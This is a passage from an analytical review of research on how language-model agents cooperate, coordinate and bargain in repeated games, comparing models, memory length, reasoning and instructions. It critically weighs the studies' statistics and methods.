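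Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. The evidence is a table of averages for each developer, which doesn't show how much of the variation any of these factors explains. We calculate from the 25 models' average rates that the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance between them, but sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes as the developers' would account for 25 per cent on average.

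Capability may be just as important. The nine models that Affonso classes as frontier cooperated 55 per cent of the time on average, compared with 30 per cent for the other 16, most of which were cheaper. This distinction accounts for about 36 per cent of the variance in the models' cooperation rates, while a random split into groups of the same sizes would account for 4 per cent on average.

These figures don't show that capability causes cooperation, because the two sets of models played different opponents. The frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, and only once in each setting. The other models also played against one another, five times for each pairing, and several of them nearly always defected.

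Differences in how partners played may explain part of the gap between the two Claude models at either end of the price range. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent. After a partner cooperated, Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time and Opus 92.8 per cent. After a partner defected, both cooperated about 5 per cent of the time. But partners had just cooperated in 72 per cent of the rounds Opus faced and only 50 per cent of those Haiku faced. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded in its usual way, its cooperation rate in rounds after the first would have risen from 37 to 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for Opus, which would close a little under half of the gap. This adjustment may overcorrect, because a more cooperative player gets more cooperation from partners that reciprocate.

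Cooperation also changed between versions in no consistent direction:

| | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's small models** | GPT-4o Mini 50%, GPT-4.1 Mini 39% | GPT-5 Mini 6%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| **OpenAI's larger models** | GPT-4.1 54% | GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| **Google's Flash models** | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash 57% |
| **Google's Pro models** | Gemini 3 Pro 56% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 36% |

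The training of each particular model seems to affect cooperation more than its capability or its company's general approach does. Cooperation moved in opposite directions across successive models from different companies, and it ranges from 1.5 to 54 per cent among OpenAI's models. However, the estimates for the larger models rest on as few as 56 trials each.

The models also differed in how they played a known last round. Many of the games had ten rounds, as the instructions stated. Backward induction implies that perfectly rational players should defect in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54 per cent in round nine to zero in round ten, much as Kreps and colleagues' reputation model predicts. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may simply not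 have applied backward induction, which can produce the same moves.

### Remembering more

Neyman proved that limited memory can help players cooperate when they know how many rounds remain. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of memory in games without a known last round. It tested seven models with published weights: Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B from Meta, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, and Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Two or three copies of a model played up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round each time. The researchers told the models this chance and asked them to maximise their long-term rewards.

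The agents could see between zero and 80 previous rounds. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players can gain by slightly undercutting each other's claims for money. As the agents saw more of the past, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95 per cent or more in the other ten. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92 per cent when it could see two rounds to 21 per cent when it could see 80.

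Even within one game, cooperation did not decline in every model. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models, including GPT-OSS-120B, cooperated fully whether they were shown two rounds or 80. But GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 75 to 4 per cent in the public goods game, so a model's large size did not reliably prevent the decline.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record alone reduced cooperation. In the trust game, they still showed agents 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. The agents seem to have been responding to old defections that they would not have seen with a shorter memory. One accidental defection can provoke another, and a long record keeps both visible. When the researchers paired agents with memories of different lengths,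 those that saw 80 rounds cooperated less than partners that saw only two.

They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With a horizon of 80 rounds, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveller's dilemma, on which it had not trained. The model may have learned to think ahead, or it may have learned only to cooperate, since 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation. Games between copies of the model can't distinguish these explanations, because an agent that always cooperates also does well against itself. Testing the model against a defector would help.

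### Older and newer models

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested models in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas with scripted partners. Some partners tried to exploit the model with the kind of extortionate strategy that Press and Dyson discovered, and others followed a generous strategy. The researchers also gave each partner a good, bad or unknown reputation and showed the model a picture of the partner's facial expression after each round.

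The first models tested were Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which did not reason at length. Their overall cooperation rates ranged from 43 per cent for GPT-4o to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5. The newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, did reason at length and cooperated 52 to 57 per cent of the time. Cooperation therefore did not generally fall, although the public goods study might have led us to expect that it would.

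The newer models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones, a difference that an overall average would hide. The older models and a human comparison group averaged 74 per cent with the generous partners. Measuring only how often a model cooperates would make its refusal to be exploited look like a failure, even though a player who recognises extortion may be able to get better terms by refusing.

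de Melo and colleagues also tried a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. A player who understands the payoffs should always cooperate. The older models did so only about 60 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o once explained that defecting was "likely safer" after both players had defected. They seem to have treated an unfamiliar game as though it were the familiar dilemma. The newer models cooperated every time. This is good evidence that better understanding can remove a mistaken obstacle to cooperation, though the newer models played only one run in each condition.

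This result is compatible with o3's poor performance when sharing information was free. An agent that cares only about its own score has a reason to cooperate in the harmony game, but it had no reason to cooperate in the information game until the researchers paid it. Different models played the two games, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the distinction between understanding a situation and being willing to help someone else.

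In the last round against a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 cooperated if the partner had a good reputation and was more selective if the partner had a bad one. Reasoning models can therefore treat partners very similarly in general and still act in opposite ways when nobody can punish them.

### Reasoning, training or instructions?

The public goods study found that reasoning models can cooperate less, and Liu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Li and Shirado (2025). But both studies compared different models. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a cleaner test. Affonso did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. These differences are much smaller than the differences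 between models.

Liu and colleagues found larger effects when they stopped models from writing any reasoning before they moved. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully without written reasoning and only 6.9 per cent of the time with it. But they chose that comparison from the game in which the model did worst, and it cooperated fully with written reasoning in the other three games. Reasoning may reduce cooperation when it leads a model to list the other player's past defections, and increase it when it leads the model to consider future rounds. We can't predict which will happen from the amount of reasoning alone.

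De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of models differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. When the researchers reduced how much the newer models could reason, these models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so some of the improvement probably came from training. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every decision, which they didn't do in the main runs with the older models, and this might have changed how the newer models played.

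When two models receive the same instructions, the wording can affect how differently they behave. GPT-5-mini did about half as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro when Yadav and colleagues gave both a general goal, and nearly as well when they spelled out what to do. Affonso planned to test other cover stories and descriptions of the goal but did not do so on a large scale, so a ranking of models might change with different wording.

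On this evidence, the most plausible explanation for most of the variation is how each model was trained. How much extra reasoning changes a model's cooperation depends on what the model reasons about, and instructions can make up for some models' failings. Knowing a model's developer is at best a rough guide to how it was trained. Separating these influences would take a stronger experiment, such as training one model in several ways and testing each version with different amounts of reasoning and different instructions.

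The newest models Affonso tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from before mid-2026. Cooperation has changed so much between versions that later models may behave differently.

### When the agents want different things

In most of these games, every agent wants more of the same points or tokens. The battle of the sexes, the game that Easton and Weston play, is closer to a case where agents want different things. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that they did well in games that reward self-interest but worse in games that require coordination. In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 failed to follow the simple convention of taking turns.

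GPT-4 may have understood more than its moves suggest. Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, and this significantly improved coordination, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey describes the problem as a gap between predicting what others will do and acting on the prediction. The extra step gave GPT-4 no new information about the game, so a capable agent may have a skill needed for cooperation but not use it unless something prompts it to.

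*FAIRGAME* also tested the battle of the sexes, with four later models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated well from the start and almost perfectly by the end. GPT-4o coordinated moderately well and Mistral Large somewhat less well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated despite being very large. Good coordination doesn't show that the players shared the gains fairly, because one of them could get its preferred outcome every time.

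Affonso's study included the battle of the sexes too, with payoffs of 10 and 7, but its overall coordination score is weak evidence about compromise. The score combines six games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins only if the other loses. In the battle of the sexes, the frontier models also played against only three scripted partners: one that always chose the first option, one that always chose the second, and one that alternated. None of these partners could learn from the model or negotiate with it.

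One of Affonso's bargaining games is more informative. Two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. When models played each other, their average demands lay between 32 and 51 per cent, however often they cooperated in the dilemmas. Willingness to cooperate in a dilemma may therefore be a poor predictor of how hard a model will bargain. The game also has an obvious solution, because the tokens are identical and can be split equally, whereas the agents who disagreed about what counts as a fair share of land had no such obvious solution.

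In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different secret objectives in a game of conquest, which the first player to reach its objective won. The players could negotiate privately, but nothing made them keep their promises. Models kept their deals more reliably than people did and more often accepted offers without making a counter-offer (67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.3 per cent). Because only one player could win, the players were rivals however different their objectives were, so these results are not clear evidence that models get on well with agents that have different goals. When O'Neill and colleagues changed the instructions to improve how agents negotiated, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent, at the expense of the other players.

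Binding agreements don't remove the difficulty either. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a test in which self-interested agents bargain and write contracts in anything from ordinary language to formal terms. Agents based on models of various sizes did poorly when their positions were asymmetric. Agents with different values will often be in asymmetric positions, since what one gives up may be worth much more or less to the other.

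*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) assigns values more directly. It uses 25 pairs of personas with opposed priorities to train models to agree on one plan for a user. For example, one persona cares most about speed, while another wants a plan for every contingency. This is close to the situation of the sisters dividing their land. But the AI system that judges the result checks only whether both agents accept the plan, so a persona could give up everything it was supposed to care about and still count as having agreed.

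Values that come from a short instruction may also be shallow. Two copies of one model can play a wheat-grower and a bird-lover and still share everything else they learned in training, including any general readiness to please. They might agree quickly because neither cares much about its assigned goal. A better experiment would score each outcome separately by wheat and by birds, and compare each agent's score with what it could get alone. Researchers could then give one side a stronger model, and later both sides, to see whether the agents find better ways to divide the land or the stronger one just takes more of it.
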